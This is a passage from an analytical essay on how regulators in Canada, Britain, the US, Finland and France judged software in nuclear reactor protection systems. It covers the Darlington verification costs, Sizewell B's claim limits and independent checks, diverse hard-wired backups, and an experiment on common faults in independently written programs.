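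Kelly's $18 million is a rough calculation, 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, which seems to mean sixty people working sixty hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. His headcount looks high, because Craigen and colleagues record a peak of 25 to 30 people. They put the cost of the whole shutdown computer system, including hardware, at about $16 million and attribute a quarter of that to verification. Elsewhere Kelly puts the spending at more than $30 million without giving a breakdown. His interest figure may also be too high, because it covers the construction cost of all four reactors, and a delay to the first did not necessarily idle the others.

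Despite these differences, both sets of figures put the cost of the inspection at no more than about ten days' interest. Kelly called the inspection affordable "as long as it didn't hold up the license". Delay was more expensive. At $20 million a month, a delay of two or three months cost $40 million to $60 million, and a year would have cost $240 million. Ontario Hydro had expected computerised shutdown to save it about $1 million.

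The inspection delayed the licence, partly because the teams were inventing the method as they went. Archinoff could choose from Ontario Hydro's best staff, but the process kept changing, and completion was always "two weeks away". Craigen and colleagues thought existing software could have automated much of the work. That would have saved labour, but finishing before the reactor was ready would have saved more.

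### Permission to operate, but not to change anything

When the regulator licensed full-power operation on 23 February 1990, it told Ontario Hydro that the shutdown software was "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term". Ontario Hydro would have to redesign it. The regulator first wanted an agreed standard for such software, and it gave Ontario Hydro until the end of April to propose how to produce one.

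The licence was provisional, and Wassyng and colleagues report that it allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. The inspection had shown that one version of the software matched its requirements. In a program without clear internal boundaries, a small change could affect the tables of many other subprograms. The regulator feared that it could not judge even a minor modification without repeating the whole inspection. The ban on changes ensured that the inspection results still applied to the software in use.

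The freeze also left in the program every discrepancy that the safety division had judged harmless. Kelly thought it perverse that the regulator ordered a rewrite after the company had spent $18 million or more proving its software correct. But the two decisions are consistent, because proving the 1990 version fit to run did not ensure that later versions could be proved fit at a reasonable cost, which was the purpose of the redesign. *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications* (Lojk and Zeng, 2010), by two officials of the regulator's successor, describes the rewrite as a condition of full approval.

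After Darlington, some managers at Ontario Hydro and AECL became reluctant to replace other hardware with computers, even where the change made technical and economic sense. They feared that licensing costs would get out of control.

### Redesigning the software so that others can check it

Ontario Hydro and AECL spent much of the 1990s on the new version. They had learned that finished code was hard to check directly against the requirements, so they added a detailed design between the two. Reviewers first proved that the design met the requirements, then that the code matched the design.

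Several of the design rules existed mainly to make those proofs easier. The designers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each one to a single module, as Parnas had recommended. They specified constants as ranges, so that an engineer could later adjust a value within its range without a new proof. Each subprogram had to read all its inputs at the start, do its calculations and then set its outputs. A program that reads a timer twice in one calculation may get two different values, which can make a proof impossible. The rule prevents this, but the program may use a reading that is a few milliseconds old.

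The new program for the first shutdown system had about 40,000 lines including comments, compared with roughly 22,000 in the old one. It took in 84 measured quantities and controlled 27 outputs. It was still easier to check, because its designers had divided it into 60 modules and reviewers could deal with one part at a time.

Lawford and Wassyng report that the analysts proved roughly 70 percent of more than 200 blocks of the design with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They argued the rest by hand, including the parts that involved timing. They also repeated by hand everything the tools had done, because a fault in the tool might have hidden an error in the software, and nobody had shown that the prover was trustworthy enough for a shutdown system. The tools were still useful because, when anyone changed a document, the team could rerun all the automated proofs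 overnight and see which had failed.

The regulator could now check much less of the work itself. It had agreed to the process in advance and followed the detailed procedures as they were written. When the work was finished, its staff chose a slice of the software and had the developers walk them through it. The developers could not predict which slice would be chosen, so they had to do all of the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this kind of audit as a general model.

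Auditing a slice of the software is much more likely to reveal careless work than a rare fault. Suppose an auditor checks 20 of 200 blocks, chosen at random, and recognises every error in them. If a tenth of the 200 blocks contain errors, the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one bad block. If only one block is wrong, the chance is 10 percent. A clean audit is therefore good evidence about the team and its process, but confidence that no single fault remains hidden still depends on the developers' own proofs and tests.

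### Did the inspection make the reactor safer?

Kelly concludes that the money brought "no increase in safety". He saw the work from inside, so he is a good witness to what it cost and what it left out, but he was also employed by a company that had resisted the inspection. He could not have known that safety had not improved, because that would require comparing the chance of failure before and after the inspection, and he himself says that nobody could quantify the software's reliability. If Craigen and colleagues are right that a few of the corrections involved safety, there was some gain, although its size is unknown.

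Asmis, who also had a stake in the inspection, considered it a success. He had helped to devise the regulator's strategy and, with Parnas and Madey, had written a 1991 article setting out the approach, *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*. He knew what evidence the regulator had before and after the inspection, but he had no better measure of reliability than Kelly did. He claims only that the inspection gave the regulator evidence on which to base a decision. Craigen and colleagues report that the regulator did not believe the quality of the software had improved, a view close to Kelly's.

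The favourable account by Wassyng and colleagues is mostly about the redesign. Wassyng and Lawford both worked on Darlington's software, so they were judging a method they had helped to develop. They call the 1990 exercise "extremely costly" and warn readers not to judge the later method by it. They say the method has stood the test of time but give no failure figures. Parnas reports a single error found in 15 years of use and change. That is encouraging, but a shutdown system acts so rarely that a fault in an unusual case could go unnoticed for more than 15 years.

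The regulator's strongest defence is that it had good reason to doubt the software before the inspection began. Outside experts and Ontario Hydro's own reviewers shared its concerns. Its timing was the weakest part of its record. It approved the idea in 1982 but did not settle what evidence it would accept until May 1989, when the utility had a finished program and a nearly finished power station. Ontario Hydro and AECL complained that the rules had changed during the design. Lojk and Zeng later drew a similar lesson, that the regulator should take part from an early stage.

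## Limit how much safety rests on the computer: Sizewell B

Both shutdown systems at Darlington ran on computers, so the Canadian regulator had to decide whether to trust software before it could license the station. At Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor, the designers backed up the computerised protection system with a hard-wired one. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the forerunner of ONR, therefore had to decide only how much of the plant's safety could rest on the computer.

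### Four channels and a hard-wired system

The computerised primary system has four channels, called guardlines, which run identical software. Ulbrich (2024) explains how they work in *Fallstudie*, a lecture at the Technical University of Dortmund. Each guardline has its own sensors, computers, cabling and power supply, and determines independently whether the reactor should trip. The guardlines exchange these decisions over optical links, so an electrical fault in one cannot spread to the others. Each then counts the votes in a dedicated circuit, not in software. The fourth guardline allows maintenance while the reactor is running, which is typically for 18 months between refuellings. If technicians are working on one guardline and another fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down.

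The trip logic is fairly simple. About 80 conventional logic diagrams can represent the protection of a pressurised water reactor, according to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. Welbourne had worked for NNC, an engineering company that helped to review the Sizewell software. But the program was about 100,000 lines long, partly because it also had to run the processors, pass messages between them and test itself. According to an international report quoted in Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013), each guardline had another 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Littlewood and colleagues regard such data as software too, with good reason, since a wrong setpoint can stop a correct program from tripping the reactor.

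The secondary system uses analogue circuits and covers fewer faults than the computer. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in 1989 that the computer would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults". This narrower scope helps keep the secondary system simple, because each extra fault it has to detect adds some complexity. Littlewood and colleagues thought only an extremely simple system could plausibly be free of some kinds of design fault.

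### What a claim limit does

A claim limit is the best reliability that a regulator will credit to a system, whatever its designer calculates. Ulbrich gives the Sizewell targets as one failure in 1,000 demands for a single guardline and one in 10,000 for all four together. If any two votes trip the reactor and the guardlines fail independently, the system fails only when at least three guardlines fail at once, which has a probability of about 4 × 0.001³, or four in a billion. The target of one in 10,000 is 25,000 times higher, which amounts to assuming that one guardline failure in ten disables all four.

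Welbourne puts the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single system at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, even if the system is redundant and built to the highest standards. He attributes the limit to human error in design, manufacture, operation and protection against fires and earthquakes, so it applies to relays as well as to software. British practice was to assume a failure probability no lower than one in 100,000 for redundant but identical channels. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to keep that limit for channels running the same program, and warned that complex or novel software might justify only a weaker claim. These round numbers are expert judgements, not derived from failure data.

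The inspectorate was stricter about software. In 1991 it judged that it could credit a program with a failure rate of about one in 10,000 demands if the program passed a "special case procedure", and that nobody could demonstrate a rate ten times lower. Test statistics support this judgement. Engineers at Rolls-Royce and Associates ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests on the Sizewell system. If the system had passed them all, they could have had 99.6 percent confidence that its failure rate was no higher than one in 10,000 demands, but only 42 percent confidence that it was no higher than one in 100,000.

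### Why a modest claim was enough

According to Welbourne, many regulators want the combined frequency of all radioactive releases to be below about one in a million years, and some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, can happen up to ten times a year. The overall requirement is therefore one failure in ten million demands, which is far stricter than the claim limit for any single system.

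With two systems, neither had to come close to that figure. Under the safety case, the computer could fail once in 1,000 demands and the hard-wired system once in 10,000. The inspectorate was prepared to credit the computer with a failure rate ten times lower.

That margin made the system much easier to license. Two failures in 55,000 tests would have cut confidence in a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands to about 91 percent, below the 95 percent that ONR now expects. Thirty failures would still have left more than 99 percent confidence in a claim of one in 1,000. Engineers would have had to explain and correct each failure, but one unexpected failure late in the programme need not have invalidated the safety case. The claim of one in 1,000 could also survive some mistakes in the tests. If the testers had overlooked a situation that makes up one demand in 5,000, and the program always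 failed in it, that claim could still be true, although a claim of one in 10,000 would be false.

However, the less reliability is claimed for the computer, the more faults the secondary system has to cover. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand years and only the computer can detect it. If the computer fails once in 1,000 demands, that fault alone causes an accident once in a million years, which is the plant's whole allowance. If the computer fails once in 10,000 demands, the fault uses a tenth of the allowance. Each tenfold reduction in the reliability claimed for the computer therefore requires the secondary system to cover faults that are ten times rarer.

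A mistake shared by both systems would also undermine the split. If an error in the accident analysis used for both designs made both systems fail together once in a million demands, the combined failure rate would be eleven times the required limit.

### The special case procedure

Hunns and Wainwright (1992), in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, present the inspectorate's view of the procedure, which it had devised specifically for software-based protection. The inspectorate published its requirements in 1991, and a minister summarised them in Hansard as "excellence of production", independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished system. Production was the job of Westinghouse, the American supplier. Other teams then had to build confidence in the finished product independently. Ulbrich lists five activities:

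| Activity | Who did it | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering review | NNC | Requirements, specifications, source code and data |
| Design assessment | Nuclear Electric | Whether the system and software designs met the system requirements |
| Static analysis | TA Consultancy Services | Whether the source code matched its design documents |
| Code comparison | Nuclear Electric | Whether the installed program matched the source code |
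| Dynamic testing | Rolls-Royce and Associates | How the system responded to random test cases |

The five checks were independent of Westinghouse, but not entirely of Nuclear Electric, the company that wanted the licence. Nuclear Electric, which was state-owned and was building the station, carried out two of them.

The static analysts examined the program without running it. They used MALPAS, a set of tools from a British military research establishment at Malvern. To see what each tool does, suppose a procedure should trip the reactor when a coolant pump runs below a minimum speed that depends on reactor power.

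- Control-flow analysis maps the branches and loops, and might reveal an instruction that the program can never reach.
- Data-flow analysis might show that at low power the program reads the speed limit before anything has set it.
- Information-flow analysis lists the inputs that affect each output. If the trip signal depends on the brightness of a display, something is wrong.
- Semantic analysis works through the procedure with symbols in place of numbers, and gives the exact conditions under which it trips.
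- Compliance analysis compares the procedure's behaviour with a mathematical statement of what it should do.

The analysts began with procedures that call no others and worked upwards, replacing each procedure they had already checked with a simple stand-in. This kept each proof to a manageable size. At Darlington the teams had done the equivalent work mostly by hand.

As at Darlington, the analysis came after the programming, and Ward (1993) acknowledges this in the title, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. The analysis also took the specification as given. Welbourne mentions informal reports that, once such systems are in use, about as many defects come from the requirements as from the programming. If so, the reviews by NNC and Nuclear Electric mattered as much as the proofs.

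Nuclear Electric used MALPAS to show that the binary program was equivalent to the source code. This comparison checked for errors introduced by the compiler, which the Darlington inspectors had taken on trust.

The independent checking took about 250 person-years, roughly as much as Westinghouse had already put in. Each person-year covered about 400 lines of code, compared with about 740 at Darlington, although the Sizewell figure includes more kinds of check. Littlewood and colleagues called the British experience "very expensive" for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted. Their criticism is informed, because the study group included a Nuclear Electric engineer and had the support of inspectorate staff. In theory, about 4,600 successful tests would have been enough for a claim of one in 1,000, but the other checks guarded against unrepresentative tests and unnoticed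 wrong answers.

It is harder to say what the work found. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues were still urging the organisations involved to record their experience in detail while memories were fresh. A count of the faults found by each method would have helped later projects choose between the five activities. The procedure itself survived, and ONR now calls it a "multi-legged procedure". Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins will use MALPAS again at Hinkley Point C, in the largest proof yet attempted with it.

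### The British Computer Society's objection

The hard-wired secondary system became the main point of dispute. In July 1992, The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety was worried about undetected design faults in the software and about faults that the secondary system did not cover. The inspectorate had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure. The company denied that the system was inadequate and said it would reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, as the law required.

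The British Computer Society, a professional body, also raised concerns in an open letter to the inspectorate in January 1993. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) describes the letter's seven recommendations. The society objected to depending on every item in a 100,000-line program. It also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, which implied that errors might remain. It suggested that Nuclear Electric upgrade the secondary system.

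Roy White, the company's manager for control and instrumentation at Sizewell, called the letter very positive and said the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. By March both organisations had considered the letter. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate thought the letter raised no safety issue that it was not already addressing, and Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the primary system and expected no delay or extra cost.

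White was right about the more frequent faults, for which the safety case allowed the computer to fail once in 1,000 demands because the hard-wired system backed it up. The society's case was better for rare faults, which only the computer covered. Its phrase "every item" was an exaggeration, since a typical processor held between 10,000 and 40,000 lines of code and no single trip depended on the whole program. But about half the code in a typical processor was common functions, so a mistake in them could affect many trips at once. Nuclear Electric's reply, as the minister relayed it, concerned the primary system and did not answer the request for a stronger secondary one.

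The regulator also had reservations about the claimed safety levels. In October 1993 a reader of The Risks Digest (1993), an online forum on computer hazards, summarised a BBC news item about a report from the Health and Safety Executive, the inspectorate's parent body. According to the summary, the Executive considered the software "of a high quality" but doubted that it could achieve those levels. A claim limit allows a regulator to approve good software while giving it less credit than the designers wanted.

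### Whether the software delayed the station

In November 1990, Nuclear Electric planned to begin loading fuel in December 1993. The inspectorate would not allow this until it had approved the safety case for the whole protection system (Hansard, 1990). In October 1993, a minister said that the inspectorate had not finished assessing the computer (Hansard, 1993). Loading began on 17 September 1994, about nine months later than planned.

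The station was nevertheless almost on time by its original schedule. Fuel loading began within 73 months of the first structural concrete, against 72 in the committed programme (Hansard, 1995). The December 1993 date dates from a period when construction was ahead of schedule. The software may have used up some of that lead, but it cannot have delayed the station by more than about a month against the original plan.

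The best-documented delay was over the station's radioactive discharges, not its computers. In April 1994 the government's pollution inspectorate required public consultation on the discharges. Wilkie (1994), in *Pollution ruling delays Sizewell B*, reports that Nuclear Electric expected this to cost at least £30 million, and that each day of delay would lose £500,000 in electricity sales. In 1991 the company had also abandoned Cegelec's P20 software system and ordered a replacement from Westinghouse. P20 was separate from the protection system, although the two are easy to confuse.

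Sizewell avoided a dispute like Darlington's partly because its regulator acted sooner. According to Hansard (1992), the inspectorate had met regulators from Canada, France and the United States over several years, and Welbourne says it had learned from the Canadian experience. It published its requirements about three years before fuel loading, whereas the two sides at Darlington agreed on a procedure only nine months before the full-power licence. Much of the checking at Sizewell could therefore happen during construction. But the requirements still came three years after construction began, which was late to influence the design.

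### Three decades of operation

Sizewell B has generated electricity since February 1995. The regulator's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (ONR, 2025) found the operator's review of control and instrumentation and all other engineering topics adequate. It found no immediate safety concern that would require a shutdown. In August 2026, the regulator reported no outstanding issue that would prevent the reactor from restarting after its latest planned shutdown (ONR, 2026). Control and instrumentation specialists had taken part in the inspections for that shutdown.

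This record is reassuring about maintenance and general reliability, but it provides little evidence about the chance of failure on demand. If the protection system had met one real demand a year for thirty years without failing, that would show only that it fails less than about once in seven demands, with 99 percent confidence. With ten demands a year, the limit would be about one in 66. Neither result comes close to demonstrating a failure rate of one in 1,000, so the safety case still depends mainly on the evidence from before 1995.

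The 2025 assessment also judged the operator's reviews of fault analysis and of internal and external hazards inadequate, and ONR required the operator to resubmit them. ONR did not say that the protection system was at fault. But this finding matters more for this design than the good engineering ratings, because the division of work between the computer and the hard-wired system depends on how often each fault is likely to occur. If a supposedly rare fault turned out to be common, the plant could be relying on the computer alone for something the secondary system should cover.

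## Require a backup built differently: the American and European rules

Britain accepted the computer at Sizewell B partly because it had a hard-wired backup. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a similar idea as policy, first for new reactor designs and later for digital upgrades at existing plants. An applicant must assume that a shared fault disables every channel of the digital system at once, and show that the plant would still cope. The applicant does not have to estimate how likely the fault is.

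### The four points of the 1993 policy

According to the US National Academies, the NRC's staff had decided by 1992 that software design errors were "credible" causes of common-mode failures. The staff argued to the commissioners that one error could defeat several layers of defence as well as the redundant channels, because digital systems now handled monitoring, control, shutdown and emergency cooling. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that such failures in hardware tend to be spread over time, so technicians often have a chance to find the first one before the others follow.

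NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives the policy in four points:

1. The applicant assesses the diversity of the proposed system and the plant's layers of defence, to show that it has dealt with common-cause failures.
2. For every event in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant assumes each possible common-cause failure and works out what would happen.
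3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant provides a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that serves instead. It must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable both.
4. The control room has displays and manual controls, independent of the computer, with which operators can start critical safety functions themselves.

The commissioners relaxed the staff's draft in two ways. They allowed a "best-estimate" analysis, which uses realistic assumptions about the plant instead of pessimistic ones, because an accident combined with a common-cause failure is more severe than the events a plant must be designed for. They also dropped the requirement that the manual controls meet the full standard for safety equipment, and left hard wiring to case-by-case judgement. The manual controls had drawn the most opposition. One letter to the NRC called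 them the staff's "most controversial specific position", and added that nobody insists on a mix of turbine and piston engines in an aircraft. The comparison is weaker for software, because identical programs share every fault.

### One accident, step by step

Suppose a large pipe carrying cooling water breaks. Losing the water stops the chain reaction in this type of reactor, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so pumps have to refill the vessel quickly. The digital protection system would normally start the pumps, but under the second point, the applicant assumes that it sends no signal.

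The applicant first checks whether any other equipment would start the pumps. If not, the operators might start them from the independent panel. Suppose the analysis shows that the fuel needs water within two minutes, but the operators need ten minutes to recognise the break and act. The panel then satisfies the fourth point of the policy but not the third, so the plant needs a second automatic system that starts the pumps when the pressure falls. Waterman, of the NRC's staff, gave an advisory committee the same example of a large break in which an operator would be too slow and a diverse system would have to start low-pressure injection.

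The second system can be ordinary industrial equipment if it is good enough for the job. The panel alone might be enough for a small leak that gives the operators an hour to act. Applicants have also satisfied the NRC by relying on equipment the plant already had, building diversity into the digital system, or calculating that the consequences would be acceptable.

### Do different designs fail independently?

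According to Nuclear Engineering International, a designer who can claim a high degree of diversity between two systems may multiply their failure probabilities directly. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to achieve this independence with software alone, by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote.

In 1984 John Knight tested the idea with Nancy Leveson, who later analysed Darlington's software. Their 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes the experiment. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The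 students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. The researchers compared 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

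The effect of adding a second version depended heavily on which version was added. The table pairs Program 8 from Virginia, which failed 323 times, with four programs from Irvine.

| Partner for program 8 | Partner's own failures | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 24 | 260 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Program 12 | 427 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Program 14 | 1,368 | 0.4 | 26 |
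| Program 20 | 936 | 0.3 | 323 |

Every time program 8 was wrong, program 24 was right but program 20 was also wrong. Program 20 would therefore have been useless as a backup for program 8, although it had passed its acceptance tests like the others.

The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from the specification.

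The experiment has limits. The programmers were students, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and only one problem was tested. The researchers also counted a failure if any of the 241 outputs was wrong, although only one output was the launch decision. Two programs that failed together may still have made the right decision, so joint failures on the launch decision could have been much rarer. Supporters of multiple versions attacked the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than independence would predict, but are not worthless. The table supports this, since three of the four partners would have caught most of program 8's failures.

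Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that minor differences in how teams work would do little to prevent shared faults. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with extra versions again because language models have made them cheap to produce. These versions may still share faults, particularly if one model writes them all.

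Even a small overlap between two systems is expensive. Suppose the computer fails with probability p, the backup fails with probability q, and a fraction β of the computer's failures have a cause that also disables the backup. Both then fail with probability

p × [β + (1 − β) × q].

If the backup fails on one demand in a thousand, its benefit shrinks as follows:

| Share of computer failures that also disable the backup | Factor by which the backup cuts unprotected demands |
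|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 500 |
| 1 percent | 91 |
| 10 percent | 10 |

In the 1 percent case, making the backup ten times more reliable would raise the factor only from 91 to 99, while halving the overlap would raise it to 167. Money is therefore better spent on making the backup more different from the main system than on making it more reliable.

Nobody can measure an overlap of 1 percent in systems that almost never fail, so regulators look for differences that rule out whole classes of shared fault. In research for the NRC, Mays, Muhlheim and colleagues graded such strategies from different technologies down to different architectures. An analogue circuit cannot contain a software fault, so the case for its independence is stronger than it would be for a second program. But the circuit can still share a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken accident analysis with the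 computer.

### The European Pressurised Reactor

The European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) is the design under construction at Hinkley Point C. In the version that EDF and AREVA first offered to Britain, all the control and safety systems ran on software, using two platforms (families of hardware and software). The main protection system used Teleperm XS, which was made for nuclear plants. SPPA-T2000, a general industrial product, controlled the plant in normal operation and also provided some protection. The same company had originally developed both platforms.

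The companies claimed that the first platform would fail on one demand in 100,000 and the second on one in 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives one in a billion, a hundred times better than the claim for Sizewell B's computer and its hard-wired partner. The Health and Safety Executive's 2009 *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* predicted that the individual claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The claim for Teleperm XS was ten times beyond the usual British limit. The companies could not easily weaken their claims, because their own study showed that more credible figures would bring the plant's estimated risk close to or above the regulator's basic safety levels. The assessors also found that less important systems could send commands to the protection system, so a fault in ordinary controls might interfere with a shutdown.

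Finland's regulator, STUK, raised queries in December 2008. Britain followed with a formal letter in April 2009 (HSE, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, 2009), and France's regulator, ASN, objected in October. In November the three published a common position (ASN, *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, 2009). They said the EPR's original design broke the principle that safety systems should be independent of control systems, because the two were so intricately connected. They asked for changes but let each company propose its own, and did not insist on a hard-wired backup.

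For Britain, EDF and AREVA agreed to make communication one-way, from the protection system outwards. They cut their reliability claims to one failure in 10,000 demands for Teleperm XS and one in 100 for SPPA-T2000, and added a hard-wired, non-computerised safety system with a claim of one in 1,000. The three figures still multiply to one in a billion, but the plant depends less on the two computers being different. Even if every fault in Teleperm XS also disabled SPPA-T2000, the hard-wired system, if independent of both, would bring the combined figure to one in ten million for the accidents it covers.

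The new system has four divisions and acts when two of them signal that action is needed. After 30 minutes operators take over, using manual controls connected directly to the switchgear for pumps and valves. The second computerised system also gained functions. It can now trip the reactor on high pressure in the pipes leaving the core if the feedwater supply and the main protection system both fail. ONR counted this among several significant improvements.

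The non-computerised backup system uses UNICORN, a first-of-its-kind platform designed specifically for Hinkley Point C. Its circuits should be easier to analyse than a program, but they have no record of operation in a power station. In September 2024, ONR inspectors were checking whether the project team had learned from problems in one round of factory tests before it started the next.

France chose a different remedy. Flamanville 3 was further along, so EDF duplicated some safety functions across the two existing platforms. ASN had told EDF in October 2009 that it could not confirm the safety of SPPA-T2000, but later lifted its reservations. The joint statement had promised "equivalent high levels of safety" whichever solution each country chose. That is doubtful for a shared software fault, because two computers with a common origin are a weaker defence than a computer and an analogue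 circuit. The regulators published no figure for the difference.

ONR (2024) reviewed its own influence on the British design after the Hinkley Point C project blamed rising costs partly on British regulations. It judged the backup proportionate and noted that the resistance of hard-wired circuits to cyber-attack had become a greater benefit since 2012. It also cited Finland's decision to include such a backup as a sign that the effort was not disproportionate, but this is weak evidence about cost, given how the Finnish project turned out. ONR conceded that the changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. However, the companies never argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, although British law would have allowed them to.

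### Olkiluoto 3: late approval and late design

Olkiluoto 3, the first EPR to start construction, was due to enter service in May 2009 but did not begin regular production until April 2023. Its design already included a hard-wired backup when British assessors asked for one, so the backup requirement does not appear to have caused the long argument over its control systems. That argument concerned independence, documentation and the detailed design.

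The project was behind schedule before the argument began. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the first year of delay came from poor quality control and from underestimating the amount of detailed design. Control systems became critical to the schedule later. In 2012 the owner, TVO, said that planning, documentation and licensing of the automation were all incomplete and behind the supplier's timetable, according to World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto 3 delayed beyond 2014*. A regulator cannot approve a design that the supplier has not finished, so late engineering caused some of the wait for approval.

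STUK approved the architecture in April 2014, more than five years after its first queries. Dalton (2014), in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*, reported that the project was by then about seven years behind schedule, partly because of document checks. STUK still wanted more analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Later that year, Engineering News' *Olkiluoto 3 European pressurised reactor project, western Finland* called control-system approval the "principal driver of recent delays".

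The companies disagreed about the cause. The supplier, a consortium of AREVA and Siemens, blamed disagreements with TVO over the control system (Power Technology's *EPR Construction Site Finland*), while TVO held the supplier responsible for the timetable. The contract had a fixed price, so both sides had money at stake in the dispute.

Approval of the architecture cannot explain most of the fourteen years, since nine of them came afterwards. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in commissioning of Finnish EPR* lists slow testing, cracks in valves, faulty parts in diesel generators and a vibrating pipe among the later causes. The late approval probably still had effects after 2014, because nobody can fully test automation before its design is settled. STUK might have avoided some of these effects by raising its queries before construction began. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*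 made the same point in 2009, noting that changes were harder at the Finnish and French sites, where building was well advanced, than in Britain, where the studies had to come first.

### The industry's objection and the regulators' reply

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, argued against the 1993 policy in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022). A diverse system needs its own equipment, engineering and maintenance, and Campbell argued that this cost discourages plants from replacing obsolete controls with safer digital ones. One utility cut the reactor trips associated with its feedwater and turbine controls by 74 to 95 percent after digital upgrades. Because those were ordinary control systems, the figures suggest that digital controls can reduce the number of demands on a protection system, but not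 that the protection system's identical channels are unlikely to fail together.

His argument about requirements is stronger. Research had found that errors in system requirements were the leading contributor to events at nuclear plants. If engineers build the computer and its backup from the same mistaken requirement, both will do the wrong thing and still pass their tests. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, likewise considers diversity of limited value against such errors. Campbell wanted applicants to be able to use modern hazard analysis, which had found design errors in trials where the analysts did not know about them beforehand.

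A second system can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. If the computer and the backup each cause one false trip every twenty years on average, the plant will have one every ten years. Designers can make false trips less frequent by requiring more than one channel in the backup to agree before it acts, as in the British EPR, but the extra channels must also be maintained.

Campbell also thought the NRC had read its own regulation too narrowly. The regulation requires "design techniques, such as functional diversity", to the extent practical. He has a good case on the wording, because it mentions diversity as an example. The 1993 policy went further, requiring a diverse means whenever a shared fault could disable a safety function.

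Some of the NRC's own advisers were once sceptical about these failures. Its independent review committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, called them "conjectured" in *Diversity* (1994). By 2022 the committee was listing specific ways software could cause them, including a processor that locks up without warning and a program that runs out of time before completing every safety function. It considered manual controls that do not depend on software an important defence.

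The staff's main reply was that nobody could credibly estimate the probability of a shared software fault. Dorman explained that existing risk models do not represent software components in enough detail to compare design techniques. The staff therefore would not accept an argument that good design had made the fault rare enough to ignore in the most important systems. They would accept a deliberately pessimistic figure. Suppose the large pipe break happens once in 100,000 years, and the analyst assumes that a shared fault disables the computer on one demand in 1,000. Without an automatic backup, the unprotected accident would occur once in 100 million years, and a regulator might reasonably decide that a second system was unnecessary. For an event that happens every year, the same assumption gives an unprotected accident once in 1,000 years, and the case for a backup is overwhelming.

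The original policy applied to every accident in the safety analysis, however rare. The Commission revised it in 2023 to allow arguments based on risk (Veil, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The industry had asked the staff to extend this flexibility to the manual controls, but the staff had refused. Without an independent panel, a shared fault that disabled the computer would leave operators in the control room with no way to stop the chain reaction, cool the core, keep water in the reactor or seal the containment building.

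## Count what restriction cost and what risk remained

A diverse backup, a claim limit or a line-by-line inspection costs money, and each leaves some risk. To judge such a restriction, a regulator has to count the delay, the spending on verification, the safety functions the plant went without, the failures of ageing equipment that stayed in service, and the faults the checks missed. Delay and verification are the easiest to price. At Darlington, on the lower set of estimates, the delay cost at least ten times as much as the inspection. Estimating the other items requires records of how equipment fails, and those records are patchy for both old and new technology.

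### The Canadian trip computers up to 1991

The record most favourable to computers comes from the CANDU shutdown systems. In the figures published in 1991, which reportedly cover 288 computer-years, every computer failure was safe and about one conventional failure in four was potentially unsafe. AECL, which designed the reactors and had an interest in the result, most likely compiled them. In *Exploiting digital systems technology to improve nuclear safety*, AECL also credited 20 years of computer control with giving CANDU plants some of the lowest rates of forced outages and false trips of any reactor type.

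The comparison means little unless we know how many failures it is based on. If one in four computer failures were unsafe, five failures would still all be safe about 24 percent of the time. Twenty failures would all be safe only 0.3 percent of the time, so observing twenty safe failures and no unsafe ones would be strong evidence that computers fail more safely than relays.

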